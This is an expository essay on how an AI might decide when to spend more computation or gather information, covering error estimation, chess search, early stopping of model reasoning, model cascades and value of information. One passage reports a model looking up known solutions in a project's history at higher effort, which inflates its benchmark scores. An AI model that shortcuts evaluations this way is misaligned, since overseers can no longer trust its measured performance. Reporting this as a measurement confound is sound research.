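Once an AI has decided to refine a simulation, it need not add detail everywhere. *A pedagogical review on a posteriori error estimation in Finite Element computations* (2021) explains that complicated features in some parts of a simulation may not affect the number an engineer wants (the quantity of interest), in which case the simulation does not have to capture them accurately. Goal-oriented error estimation identifies the parts of the simulation that affect this quantity.

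The standard technique is the dual-weighted residual method, which Rannacher, in *Adaptive Finite Element Methods for Partial Differential Equations*, sets out in general form:

1. Solve the problem on the current grid.
2. For each cell, calculate the residual, which measures how far the computed solution is from satisfying the original equations there.
3. Solve a second problem, the dual or adjoint problem, to find a weight for each cell. The weight measures how strongly an error in that cell would affect the quantity of interest.
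4. Multiply each residual by its weight and add up the results to estimate the error in the quantity of interest.
5. Refine the cells that contribute most, and repeat until the estimated error is small enough.

The dual problem is linear even when the original is not, so solving it usually takes much less work. Rannacher used the method to calculate the drag on a cylinder in a channel, and the estimated errors were 1.3 to 2.1 times the true ones. A related problem was to reduce the drag by adjusting the pressure at two outlets. Refining the whole grid gave a drag of 3.118 with 164,928 unknowns, while refining it selectively gave 3.120 with 11,146, about a fifteenth as many.

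When an AI chooses between two actions, the natural quantity of interest is the difference in their values. The invented figures below show how the route planner's priorities depend on which quantity of interest is used. A weight of 1 for a stretch of the route means that a one-minute error there changes the result by one minute.

| Part of the map | Error | Weight for the bridge time | Weight for bridge minus ring road |
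|---|---|---|---|
| Depot street, on both routes | 4 min | 1 | 0 |
| Bridge approach | 1 min | 1 | 1 |
| Ring road junction | 0.5 min | 0 | −1 |
| Town centre, on neither route | 10 min | 0 | 0 |

To predict the van's arrival time on the bridge route, the planner should refine the depot street first. To choose between the routes, it should refine the bridge approach first, because both routes use the depot street and its error cancels in the comparison. If it refined wherever its errors were largest, it would start with the town centre, which the van never enters. The planner would not know these errors exactly, but it could estimate them from residuals.

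The error contributions to the difference are +1 and −0.5 minutes, so its total error is half a minute, although their absolute values add up to a minute and a half. *Dual Weighted Residual-driven adaptive mesh refinement to enhance biomechanical simulations* (2025) uses the absolute values to decide where to refine the mesh, and notes that the signed total should estimate the overall error more closely because positive and negative contributions can cancel.

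The method can cover more than grid spacing. According to *A Posteriori Single- and Multi-Goal Error Control and Adaptivity* (2024), researchers also use such estimates to balance errors from simplified models and from stopping a solver early. An AI could in principle use them to decide which part of its world-model to replace with a more detailed theory. But the weights are valid only for small errors near the current solution, and only for the two actions the AI is comparing. If a third action became the best option, the AI would have to calculate new weights.

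An error estimate also has to be close enough to the true error for the AI to know when to stop refining. *Signed QoI Gaps for Goal-Oriented Error Estimation* (Zhang, 2026) compares two kinds of estimate. One multiplies a measure of the total error in the original problem by a similar measure for the dual problem. This gives a reliable upper bound, but in Zhang's experiments it was up to several hundred times the true error. In the second example above, the finest lead is wrong by 0.025. A bound 300 times as large would be 7.5, and an AI that relied on it would keep refining long after the choice was settled.

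Zhang's alternative calculates the quantity of interest in two ways from the same approximate solutions, using formulas that would agree if those solutions were exact. If the true answer lies between the two results, the gap between them is one to two times the larger error. Otherwise the gap is smaller than the larger error, and much smaller when the two errors are nearly equal. Zhang therefore uses the reliable measures to decide where to refine and the gap to decide when to stop.

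## Longer search, longer reasoning and larger models

An AI can also refine a decision by using more computation without changing its description of the world. A chess program can look further ahead under the same rules, and a language model (a program trained to predict text) can write out more reasoning before it answers. Each amount of computation serves as a level, and the AI can check whether its recommendation changes from one level to the next. Game-playing programs have benefited from this check. Language models can lose most of their accuracy if they stop as soon as successive answers agree, because the length of their reasoning has no known relationship to the error in a particular answer.

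### Searching one move deeper

A chess program usually cannot search to the end of the game. It follows the possible moves to a certain depth, scores the positions it reaches with an evaluation function (a formula that estimates who is winning), and works backward, assuming each player will choose the best move available. Under iterative deepening, the program searches to a shallow depth, then one move deeper, and so on until its time runs out.

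Although the search starts again at each depth, all the shallower searches together take less time than the last one if each extra move doubles the work. *Timing Moves*, an explanation of the chess program Rival, adds that iterative deepening can often finish sooner than a single search to the same depth, because the program can first try the moves that looked best in the shallower searches.

Each search depth produces a preferred move, so the program can test for convergence with almost no extra computation. In the TalkChess thread *Time Management and Move Selection* (2018), one contributor described a common rule that cuts the time for the move a little after each depth that leaves the choice unchanged and restores the time when the choice changes.

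Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, has used both halves of this rule. In 2019, Joost VandeVondele simplified the half that saves time (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20190114-0825*, 2019). Stockfish had counted a move as stable if it had led for the last 80% of depths, and VandeVondele changed this to the last ten depths. According to the full note, *Simplify time management a bit*, a move that has led for ten depths has led for 99.9% of the search. That figure fits a search in which each depth takes twice as long as the one before, because the depths before the last ten then take only 1/1,024 of the time.

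The other half gives Stockfish more time when its preferred move keeps changing. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200916-1856* (2020), a programmer doubled this effect in September 2020 because a new evaluation function based on a neural network seemed to give steadier scores. In 186,392 long games against the previous version, the retuned version won 10,383, lost 9,877 and drew the rest. The estimated gain was 0.81 points on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64%. Both versions spent extra time on unstable choices, so the test measured the effect of the retuning, not the value of the whole rule.

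### Rules for Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search provides better evidence on whole rules. This method simulates many games from the current position, tries promising moves more often, and usually plays the move it has tried most. Baier and Winands (2015), in *Time Management for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, compared several ways to divide a fixed amount of time among the moves of a game. Each win rate in the table is based on 5,000 games. The Go program played against a different program, GNU Go. For games other than Go, the opponent was the same program without the rule, so 50% means no improvement.

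| Rule | Go | Connect-4 | Breakthrough | Othello |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stability rule | 25.5% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Search longer if the most-tried move does not have the highest value | 33.6% | 54.9% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Search longer if the two most-tried moves are close | 32.6% | 58.7% | 53.1% | 50.0% |
| Stop early if the runner-up is unlikely to catch up | 39.1% | 65.0% | 58.2% | 54.8% |

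The second and third rules both test whether the choice is still unsettled, and the third is a form of the margin rule. The last rule depends on whether the remaining search could still change the choice. Suppose a program has planned 1,000 simulated games and played 600, of which 350 began with the leading move and 150 with the runner-up. The runner-up needs 200 more games to catch up, and 400 remain, so it could still overtake the leading move. But if only about 40% of the remaining games will begin with the runner-up, it will get about 160 more, and the program can stop. In Go, 40% worked best, and this looser rule did better than stopping only when the choice could no longer change.

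Some of these gains have little to do with stability. A program that spent more time on the early moves of a Go game won 32.0% of its games, almost as many as one that searched longer in close cases. The early-stopping rule also gave every move a larger initial time allowance, because the program was not expected to use all of it. Without the larger allowance, safe stopping won 25.3% of games in Go, no better than having no rule. Stopping early helped only when the program could spend the saved time on other moves.

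Human players seem to divide their time in a similar way. Lichess' *Position vs Time* summarizes a study by Russek and colleagues of 12.5 million online games. The researchers compared Stockfish's estimated chance of winning at depths 1 and 15. Players thought longer in positions where the estimate changed more, and stronger players followed this pattern more closely. The summary also gives a position in which the estimate does not change but only one king move saves the draw, so a player who saw a stable estimate and moved at once could easily lose.

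### When deeper search makes choices worse

Deeper search can also make a program play worse, an effect Dana Nau called game-tree pathology. In *Decision Quality as a Function of Search Depth on Game Trees* (1983), Nau proved that for an infinite class of game trees, searching deeper makes the choice more and more random.

A small calculation shows how. Suppose every position offers two moves, the values of different positions are unrelated, and the player to move can win 61.8% of positions at every depth. The evaluation function is wrong 10% of the time, also at every depth. A position is lost when both moves lead to positions that the opponent can win. If the program misjudges either of them, it will score the lost position as a win, and the chance of this is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. It mistakes a win for a loss only about 7% of the time, but the average of the two rates is 13%, up from 10%. This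 average rises again with each extra move of depth.

| Depth of search | Chance of choosing the losing move when only one move wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 14% |
| 5 | 19% |
| 7 | 25% |
| 9 | 31% |

An evaluation function that was more accurate deeper in the tree could offset the growth in errors. In this example, when errors are rare, the error rate would have to fall by about a fifth with each extra move just to keep the choice equally good.

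Chess programs generally play better when they search deeper. One reason is that neighbouring positions tend to have similar values. A player who is a queen ahead, for example, is usually still ahead two moves later. In *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), Nau compared two artificial games and found pathology in the one with unrelated position values but not in the one where nearby positions had similar values. *On the Nature of Pathology in Game Searching* (Judea Pearl, 1983) adds that some lines end early, in checkmate for instance, so the program can score them exactly. In *When Is It Better Not to Look Ahead?* (2010), Nau, Luštrek and colleagues found in simulations that pathology is more likely when there are many possible moves, when neighbouring positions differ in value, and when the evaluation function can return only a few distinct scores.

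In a pathological tree, an AI that kept searching deeper until its recommendations agreed would move to steadily worse search depths. It could not tell from the recommendations alone that the shallow search was best. It would have to compare the results of games played at different depths, which is a form of validation.

### Stopping when the answer stops changing

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. This can improve the answer but makes it slower and more expensive. In *Stop When Reasoning Converges*, Min, Vaccarino and colleagues (2026) found that five such models produced 41% to 52% of their reasoning tokens (words or parts of words) after reaching their final answer. An obvious way to save these tokens is to ask the model for a provisional answer at intervals and stop when the answer no longer changes.

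Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, tested this rule. After each sentence of reasoning, their program inserted a marker that made the language model answer at once. It ended the reasoning when ten successive answers were identical. These are the results for QwQ-32B on four of their five sets of questions:

| Questions | Accuracy with full reasoning | Accuracy with early stopping | Tokens saved |
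|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (NaturalQuestions) | 41.6% | 43.0% | 45% |
| School arithmetic (GSM8K) | 96.8% | 89.0% | 55% |
| Harder mathematics (MATH-500) | 98.0% | 59.0% | 77% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 76.7% | 20.0% | 81% |

The rule worked on questions that needed hardly any reasoning but failed badly on those that needed a lot. When Min and colleagues reran it on a newer model, Qwen3-30B, average accuracy on five question sets fell from 81.7% to 23.2%.

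Both this rule and Stockfish's require ten identical results, but the ten cover very different amounts of work. Ten depths account for nearly all the work in a chess search. The full reasoning on the competition problems averaged 12,160 tokens, so if a sentence has about 20 tokens, ten sentences are less than 2% of it. Successive sentences are therefore almost the same level of fidelity, like two grids with a refinement ratio close to 1, and an early guess can easily stay unchanged through ten of them. A rule that compared answers at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens would be closer to grid refinement.

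Liu and Wang also measured how much of its reasoning a language model had completed when it settled on its final answer. On competition problems, this was most often about 90%. But one can calculate this figure only after the reasoning has finished, because an answer that has held for a hundred sentences may still change in the next.

Min and colleagues added a second test. Their program, PUMA, compares the meaning of each new reasoning step with the previous one and asks for a provisional answer only when the reasoning has begun to repeat itself. It stops the reasoning if the language model is more than 98% confident in that answer and gives the same answer at the next repetition without a noticeable drop in confidence. A fallback rule ends long runs of repetition. Across five language models, PUMA saved 26.2% of tokens on average with no loss of accuracy. On one of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B,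 requiring matching answers helped, but less than requiring confidence. Removing the matching requirement lowered PUMA's score from 60.2% by 2.9 percentage points, and removing the confidence requirement lowered it by 6.5.

A stopping rule can also compare probabilities instead of answers. *Think Less, Know More* (2026) calculates how likely the language model is to give each possible answer after successive steps, and stops when these probabilities barely change. If the probability of the leading answer fell from 95% to 55%, the answer would stay the same, but this rule would detect the change.

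### When more reasoning lowers accuracy

A model's full reasoning does not always give the best answer, although early stopping assumes that it does. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told language models that someone has an apple and an orange, added irrelevant mathematical statements, and then asked how many fruits the person has. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy fell to between 85% and 90% as the reasoning got longer. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for its shortest answers to 30% for its longest.

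Long answers are often less accurate simply because hard questions take longer. To control for difficulty, Gema and colleagues collected five answers to each question and compared the shortest with the longest. The longest answers were less accurate on questions they had designed to produce failures, but they found no such decline on standard arithmetic tests.

Too much reasoning can also make a model worse at choosing between actions. *Brief Is Better* (2026) tested a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on picking the right software function for each of 200 tasks. It was right 44% of the time with no reasoning, 64% with reasoning limited to 32 tokens and 25% with a limit of 256. A version with about five times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) scored 40.5%, 82.5% and 18% under the same three conditions.

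Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, looked for cases in which a language model reached the right answer partway through its reasoning and then lost it. They cut off each chain of reasoning at every step and forced an answer. If the models had always stopped at the first correct answer, their accuracy would have been up to 21% higher. This overstates what better stopping could achieve, because nobody knows the correct answer in advance and some of the early correct answers were probably lucky. Random guessing among four options at five points would produce at least one correct answer 76% of the time. However, this pattern was more common in questions without listed options (24%) than in multiple-choice questions (11%), so luck is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Ordinary early stopping shortened the reasoning but did not prevent these losses.

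Newer systems let users choose a level of effort, such as low, medium or high. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, gave 89 computing tasks to GPT-5.6-sol. At extra-high effort, it solved five tasks that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved. Each task ran only once per level, and a follow-up with four runs per task found such reversals about as often as chance would produce them. If a system solves a task half the time at both levels, a single run at each will give different results half the time. An AI that compares its effort levels should therefore also measure how often repeated runs at the same level give different results.

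Averages can hide reversals in individual decisions. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro marked 200 answers at two levels of effort, one using about four times as many reasoning tokens as the other. It agreed with the reference marks 84% of the time at both levels, but ten decisions differed between the two.

More effort can also change how a system approaches a task. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol on programming problems whose correct solutions were in the project's history. The model looked up the solution in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75% at extra high effort. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. So a comparison of the two effort levels on the original tasks partly reflects how often the model looked up the answer.

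### Why reasoning has no grid spacing

A user may be unable to set the length of a chain of reasoning as exactly as an engineer can set the spacing of a grid. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), a request for 256 tokens produced 433, while generous limits were not fully used. Accuracy hardly changed with the limit.

Even with exact control of the length, there is no rule like E = C h^p for the remaining error. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) forced a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 to stop or continue at set lengths on 60 competition problems. Its accuracy was 37.8% at 2,000 tokens, 46.5% at 4,000 and 53.8% at 8,000. With these gains of 8.7 and 7.3 points, the formulas for a grid refinement study give an observed order of 0.25 and an extrapolated accuracy of 92%. But the highest accuracy measured was 55.8%, at 12,000 tokens, and it fell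 to 54.9% at 16,000.

(The paper also counts changes from right to wrong answers and from wrong to right. These counts cannot all be correct, because they show more harmful changes than helpful ones between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, a range over which accuracy rose.)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) instead describes accuracy as rising in proportion to the logarithm of the number of tokens. Each doubling of tokens then adds the same amount of accuracy, so the convergence ratio R is 1 and the results approach no limit. This curve must eventually fail because accuracy cannot exceed 100%.

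Model size does have something like an error law. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to hundreds of language models with N parameters and D tokens of training text:

prediction error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

With the same amount of training text, doubling the number of parameters cuts the middle term by about 21%, which resembles a numerical method of order 0.34. But the formula gives the average error in predicting the next token over a large body of text, not how close a language model is to the right answer to a given question or whether a larger one will recommend the same action. Developers also train each size separately, often on different data, so the larger model does not refine the smaller one the way a fine grid refines a coarse one.

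### Passing difficult questions to a larger model

A model cascade gets several answers to each question from one or more cheap language models and passes the question to a more expensive model if the answers differ. In *Large Language Model Cascades with Mixture of Thoughts Representations for Cost-Efficient Reasoning*, Yue and colleagues (2023) took several answers from GPT-3.5 and used GPT-4 when they were too inconsistent. On six sets of reasoning questions, the cascade was about as accurate as GPT-4 alone at 40% of the cost. *Agreement-Based Cascading for Efficient Inference* (Kolawole and colleagues, 2024) uses a group of different models at each stage and passes a question to the next stage when they disagree.

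These cascades resemble the commenter's proposal, except that a decision gap leads to more computation rather than more information about the world. They also show the proposal's main danger, because a question never reaches the larger model if the smaller ones agree on a wrong answer.

Sun and colleagues avoided this danger by using an outside check. Their procedure tries each task at the lowest effort and repeats it at the highest only if the result fails the check. On the computing tasks, GPT-5.6-sol succeeded 88.6% of the time, compared with 83% at the highest effort alone, and cost 17.4% less. Part of the improvement comes from having a second attempt. If two independent attempts each succeed 80% of the time and the check is perfect, the procedure succeeds 96% of the time. It needs a reliable check, which an AI seldom has for a decision about the future. When the language models chose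 their own effort level from the task description, without a check, they did not consistently do better than if the level had been chosen at random.

### How often language models make the same mistake

Agreement between two language models is strong evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. In one set of test results, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models that picked at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines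 AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that language models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

A hypothetical cascade shows the effect on a decision. Two small language models are each right 80% of the time and cost 1 unit per question. If they disagree, a large model answers instead. It costs 20 units per question and is right on 95% of the questions it gets. In the first column of the table, the small models make mistakes independently and, when both are wrong, give the same wrong answer 10% of the time. In the second, both are wrong on 12% of all questions and give the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases.

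| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Small models agree | 64.4% | 79.2% |
| Wrong when they agree | 0.6% | 9.1% |
| Average cost per question | 9.1 | 6.2 |
| Wrong answers overall | 2.2% | 8.2% |

With shared errors, the cascade makes almost four times as many mistakes. It still looks better to anyone who sees only the costs and the rate of agreement, because agreement is higher and the cascade consults the large model less often.

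Language models agree more after discussing a question, but their agreement is then weaker evidence that the answer is correct. In *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents*, Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2025) had several models exchange answers and reasoning in rounds. In one example, two of three models first answered 17, but after the exchange two of three gave the correct answer, 13. Their program therefore accepts an answer only after agreement has lasted. It was 1.2 to 20 times faster than existing methods, and its accuracy was within 2.5% of theirs.

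Some of the agreement in their results probably came from a small model, Llama 3.1-8B, adopting stronger models' answers. On competition mathematics, it was right 3% of the time on its own and 54.4% after seeing the others' answers, and it changed its answer on 70 of 90 problems. DeepSeek-R1 changed only ten answers and rose from 70% to 72%. If Llama did copy the stronger models, its agreement afterwards was not an independent check on them.

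Two effort levels of the same language model share even more than two different models do, including any mistake in how the model reads its input. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 on 85 image-based questions that were much easier for people. Changing the model's effort setting from none to extra high multiplied the cost by nearly 100 but raised accuracy only from 2.4% to 10.6%. The paper concludes that the models it tested had enough reasoning steps but failed to extract the right evidence from the image.

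## Gathering information when models disagree

The commenter's AI would respond to every decision gap by setting the problem aside and learning more about the world. This is one of six possible responses, each suited to a different kind of uncertainty.

| Response | Uncertainty it can reduce | What the route planner might do |
|---|---|---|
| Compute more with the same model | Error from coarse steps, too few random runs or a short search | Simulate the morning's traffic 1,000 times instead of 100 |
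| Run a costlier model | Error from detail that the cheaper model leaves out | Add the traffic lights |
| Observe the world | Ignorance of current facts | Check a live camera on the bridge |
| Ask a person | Doubt about what the goal means, or about facts that only that person knows | Ask whether the package must reach the gate or the dock |
| Choose an action that is acceptable under every model | None, but it limits the harm from being wrong | Take the ring road if it is never more than five minutes slower |
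| Wait | Uncertainty that time will resolve | Hold the van until the next traffic report |

The first two responses use only information the AI already has. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) illustrates the limit of this with a Rubik's Cube. An AI that can see only one face will not discover the colours on the hidden faces by reasoning longer, so it has to turn the cube.

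If the AI needs new information, it must decide whether to ask a person or check the world. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a test for this. The AI lists several things the user might mean and estimates how likely it would be to choose each action under each meaning. It measures its uncertainty in bits, where an even choice between two actions is one bit.

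In the earlier hospital example, the planner's choice of route depends on whether the firm means the gate or the dock, so its one bit of uncertainty comes entirely from the goal, and it should ask the firm which it means. If the planner would be evenly split between the routes for either destination, knowing the destination would not help, and it should check the traffic. When uncertainty about both the goal and the facts is high, the AI asks the user first, because the facts it needs may depend on the answer.

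In simulated customer-service tasks, 89% of the missing information was about the world and 11% was about the user. A small language model that used the test succeeded in 28.2% of tasks, 4.6 points more than with the best earlier method. The test measures how unsure the AI is about its next action, but it doesn't account for how serious a mistake would be.

### What an observation is worth

The expected value of sample information (EVSI) takes the cost of mistakes into account. It is the expected improvement in a decision from an observation made before deciding:

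EVSI = average over possible results of (best expected value after seeing the result) − best expected value now

In an invented example, the bridge takes 40 minutes with all lanes open and 60 with one closed. The ring road always takes 45. The planner puts the chance of a closure at 20%, so the bridge's expected time is 44 minutes and the planner would choose it. Before choosing, it could phone a driver near the bridge, whose reports are right 90% of the time.

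| Driver's report | Chance of this report | Chance of a closure, given the report | Bridge | Ring road | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane closed | 26% | 69% | 53.8 min | 45 min | Ring road |
| All lanes open | 74% | 3% | 40.5 min | 45 min | Bridge |

With the report, the expected journey is 0.26 × 45 + 0.74 × 40.5 = 41.7 minutes, so the EVSI is 44 − 41.7 = 2.3 minutes. The call is worth making if it delays the van by one minute, but if it takes three minutes to reach the driver, the van should leave without the report.

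A perfectly reliable report would save three minutes. Gross (2019), in *ECE 307*, a set of lecture notes on engineering decisions, explains that no information is worth more than perfect information, and that the value of information is never negative. A decision-maker who learns nothing useful can still make the original choice.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same rule to language models that can question a user. The language model estimates the value of each possible question, subtracts a penalty for taking the user's time, and asks the question with the highest net value. It acts when no question has a positive net value.

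A more common rule is to ask whenever confidence is below some threshold, but this doesn't account for the stakes. Suppose an AI is 80% sure of its answer and loses 0.5 points for asking a question that would settle the matter. If a right answer is worth 1 point, as when Dong and colleagues' AI had to guess an animal, asking gains only 0.2 points on average, less than the 0.5 lost. If a right answer is worth 10 points, as for their medical diagnoses, asking gains 2. Their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But it relies on the language model's own probabilities, so it will underestimate the value of asking when the model is confidently wrong.

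### Which disagreements matter

In the bridge example, models with the lane open and closed always recommend different routes, but that disagreement alone does not make the call worthwhile. If the chance of a closure were 1% instead of 20%, even a perfect report would save only nine seconds on average. A perfect report would save the most time, an average of 3.75 minutes, if the chance were 25%, when the two routes have the same expected time.

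The answer must also be accurate enough to change the choice. If the driver is right only 60% of the time, a reported closure raises the probability of a closure from 20% to only 27%, and the EVSI is 12 seconds. If the driver is right less than 57% of the time, no report would change the route, so the call has no value. A one-minute call is worth making only if the driver is right more than 71% of the time.

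Epidemiologists faced this problem during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, when models predicted very different numbers of cases. In *Essential information*, Li, Bjørnstad and colleagues (2017) reran 37 of the published models for a population of 10,000. Without intervention, the predictions ranged from 184 cases to 9,887. They then compared five interventions, assuming each would change the rate it targeted by 30%. Reducing transmission at funerals ranked first in 22 of the 37 models and in the top three in 36.

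Knowing which model was right would have reduced cases by 11% on average. Knowing only the right model structure, such as whether to represent hospitals and funerals separately, would have achieved 82% of that reduction. Knowing only whether the outbreak would be large or small would have achieved 12% of it, although this disagreement had attracted the most attention. Some of the differences between structures may be artificial, because the researchers had to decide how to represent a funeral intervention in models that had no funerals.

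Models can also disagree because their users have understood the question differently. In *Multiple models for outbreak decision support in the face of uncertainty* (2023), Shea, Borchering and colleagues asked 16 teams to predict the effects of reopening workplaces during the COVID-19 pandemic. The teams even disagreed about how many days workplaces would be closed under a plan that never reopened them, because they counted from different dates. After a discussion, they all gave the same number.

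*From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models ask about the facts that matter. In 43 planning tasks, a simulated user knew facts that were missing from the records. The researchers valued each fact by the regret that the safest plan could still incur while the planner did not know whether the fact was true. In a task about blending sweets, the correct price of glucose syrup reduced the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but did not change the best blend, so that fact's value was zero. The price of maltose did change the best blend, so it was worth asking about.

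The three language models that regularly asked questions obtained 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered before submitting their first plan, along with 32% to 41% of the similar-sounding facts that made no difference. The best of them, GPT-6.1 Sol, produced an unworkable first plan in 58% of tasks. When it started with all the facts, its average loss fell from 0.60 to 0.03, on a scale where 0 is the best plan and 1 is an unworkable one.

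The value of a fact can also depend on what else the AI knows. In a task about scheduling shared rides, a 25-minute limit on each ride had no effect on its own but had a value of 0.141 once the AI knew the other facts. An AI that valued each fact separately would never ask about the limit. Hay, Russell and colleagues found the same problem with computations that are worthwhile only in combination.

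People's answers can be less informative than an AI expects. When Tang and colleagues had people play the user and reject faulty plans, 43% of their replies left out the fact needed to correct the plan, compared with 7% when a language model played the same role. An AI that has practised only with simulated users may therefore overestimate the value of asking people.

### An accurate verifier can approve the wrong updates

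Wang and colleagues apply the value of information to agents that improve themselves by proposing updates to their own policies. A program called the verifier, which takes little computation, estimates how much each update would help. A second evaluation takes more computation because it also simulates how the world would respond, such as how other drivers would react to a new way of changing lanes. The agent can run this second evaluation on only a few updates.

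An agent might not seem to need the costlier evaluation if its verifier is accurate on average. Wang and colleagues prove that this is not enough. Suppose there are n policies whose true values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The verifier scores them all correctly except for two neighbours, whose values it swaps. Each of those two scores is wrong by 1 / (n − 1), so the average error over all policies is

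2 / [n (n − 1)]

With 100 policies, the average error is about 0.0002, so the verifier's ranking is almost perfect. But suppose the agent has the better of the two swapped policies, and its improvement method always proposes switching to the worse one. The verifier will then approve every proposed update, even though each one makes the agent worse.

The proof shows that the verifier can always be wrong about the direction of a change, but not that the loss is large. With 100 policies, each bad update in the example causes a loss of only about 0.01. The 2e bound still holds, so a large loss requires a large error in at least one score.

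Wang and colleagues also limit how much the error can grow when an agent proposes different updates from those used to test the verifier. The average errors on the two sets differ by at most

√(variance of the error on the test updates × χ²)

Here χ² measures how different the two sets are. It is zero when they have the same mix of updates, and at least 99 when the agent proposes only a type that made up 1% of the test set. In that case, the bound allows the average error to be about ten standard deviations higher than in the tests.

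A verifier can also be wrong because other agents adapt to the update. In Leduc poker, a simplified card game, Wang and colleagues looked at updates that the verifier had scored as improvements. Of these, 2.5% made the agent worse when opponents had one step to respond, and 51.7% did when opponents had eight steps.

### How PIVOT-KG chooses what to evaluate

Wang and colleagues' algorithm, PIVOT-KG, chooses which updates to evaluate more carefully:

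1. The verifier gives every update a cheap score, its estimated improvement over the current policy.
2. The algorithm adjusts the scores using a statistical model of the verifier's errors. This model comes from earlier decisions for which both evaluations were available. It gives a likely correction for each update, the uncertainty in that correction, and how the errors of different updates are related.
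3. For each update it has not yet evaluated, the algorithm calculates how much the costlier evaluation would be expected to reduce the regret of the final choice. This is the EVSI. It divides the result by the cost of the evaluation.
4. It evaluates the update with the highest result, running the current policy and the update from the same starting state with the same random numbers.
5. It revises its estimates for that update and for any others with related errors.
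6. It repeats steps 3 to 5 until the budget runs out, then chooses the option with the highest expected improvement. It can also keep the current policy.

For a single update with a predicted improvement of m, and errors that follow a normal distribution, the calculation in step 3 is

EVSI = s × φ(m / s) − m × Φ(−m / s)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ(−m / s) is the area under it below −m / s. The quantity s is the standard deviation of the change that the evaluation is expected to make to the estimate. A noisier evaluation makes s smaller. These invented examples assume that the prediction has a standard deviation of 1.

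| Predicted improvement | Standard deviation of the evaluation's noise | EVSI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.198 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.008 |

In the second row, the update is almost certainly an improvement, so the evaluation is unlikely to change the choice. In the third row, the choice is uncertain, but the evaluation is too noisy to help much.

PIVOT-KG has only one kind of resource-intensive evaluation. *Multi-Information Source Optimization* (Poloczek, Wang and Frazier, 2016) presents an earlier algorithm, misoKG, that selects both the design to test and the source of information. It treats a simulator's bias separately from its noise, because repeating a simulation averages out only the noise. An AI could use the same approach to compare another run of a model that needs little compute, a run of one that needs more, and an observation of the world by their value relative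 to the resources each requires. Sifaou and Simeone choose among simulators by how much information each gives about which policy is best, but this ignores how much worse the other policies are.

### Results for PIVOT-KG

Wang and colleagues tested the algorithm on 30 decisions each from Leduc poker, the even simpler Kuhn poker, and Melting Pot, a set of simulated social situations. In 51 of the 90 decisions, the low-fidelity and high-fidelity evaluations shared no best option. They also ran three sets of tests in a driving simulator, the last with eight possible updates per decision.

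The table compares PIVOT-KG with uniform querying, which chooses the updates to evaluate at random. A positive difference means PIVOT-KG had less regret. The units differ between games, so only figures from the same game can be compared.

| Test | Costly evaluations | Regret, uniform | Regret, PIVOT-KG | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | 2 | 0.046 | 0.009 | 0.036 (0.014 to 0.064) |
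| Kuhn poker | 2 | 0.058 | 0.056 | 0.002 (0.000 to 0.006) |
| Melting Pot, main comparison | 2 | 1.742 | 0.836 | 0.906 (−0.784 to 3.401) |
| Melting Pot, smaller budget | 1 | 5.283 | 1.859 | 3.423 (0.390 to 6.944) |
| Melting Pot, shorter response | 5 | 1.035 | 1.610 | −0.575 (−1.042 to −0.180) |
| Driving, first set | 1 | 0.0492 | 0.0718 | −0.0226 (−0.0439 to −0.0008) |
| Driving, first set | 2 | 0.0422 | 0.0374 | 0.0049 (−0.0088 to 0.0199) |
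| Driving, first set | 4 | 0.0144 | 0.0029 | 0.0115 (0.0008 to 0.0237) |
| Driving, repeat | 2 | 0.0254 | 0.0261 | −0.0006 (−0.0143 to 0.0145) |
| Driving, repeat | 4 | 0.0037 | 0.0004 | 0.0034 (−0.0007 to 0.0099) |
| Driving, eight updates | 2 | 0.0613 | 0.0157 | 0.0456 (0.0343 to 0.0587) |
| Driving, eight updates | 4 | 0.0435 | 0.0055 | 0.0380 (0.0300 to 0.0474) |

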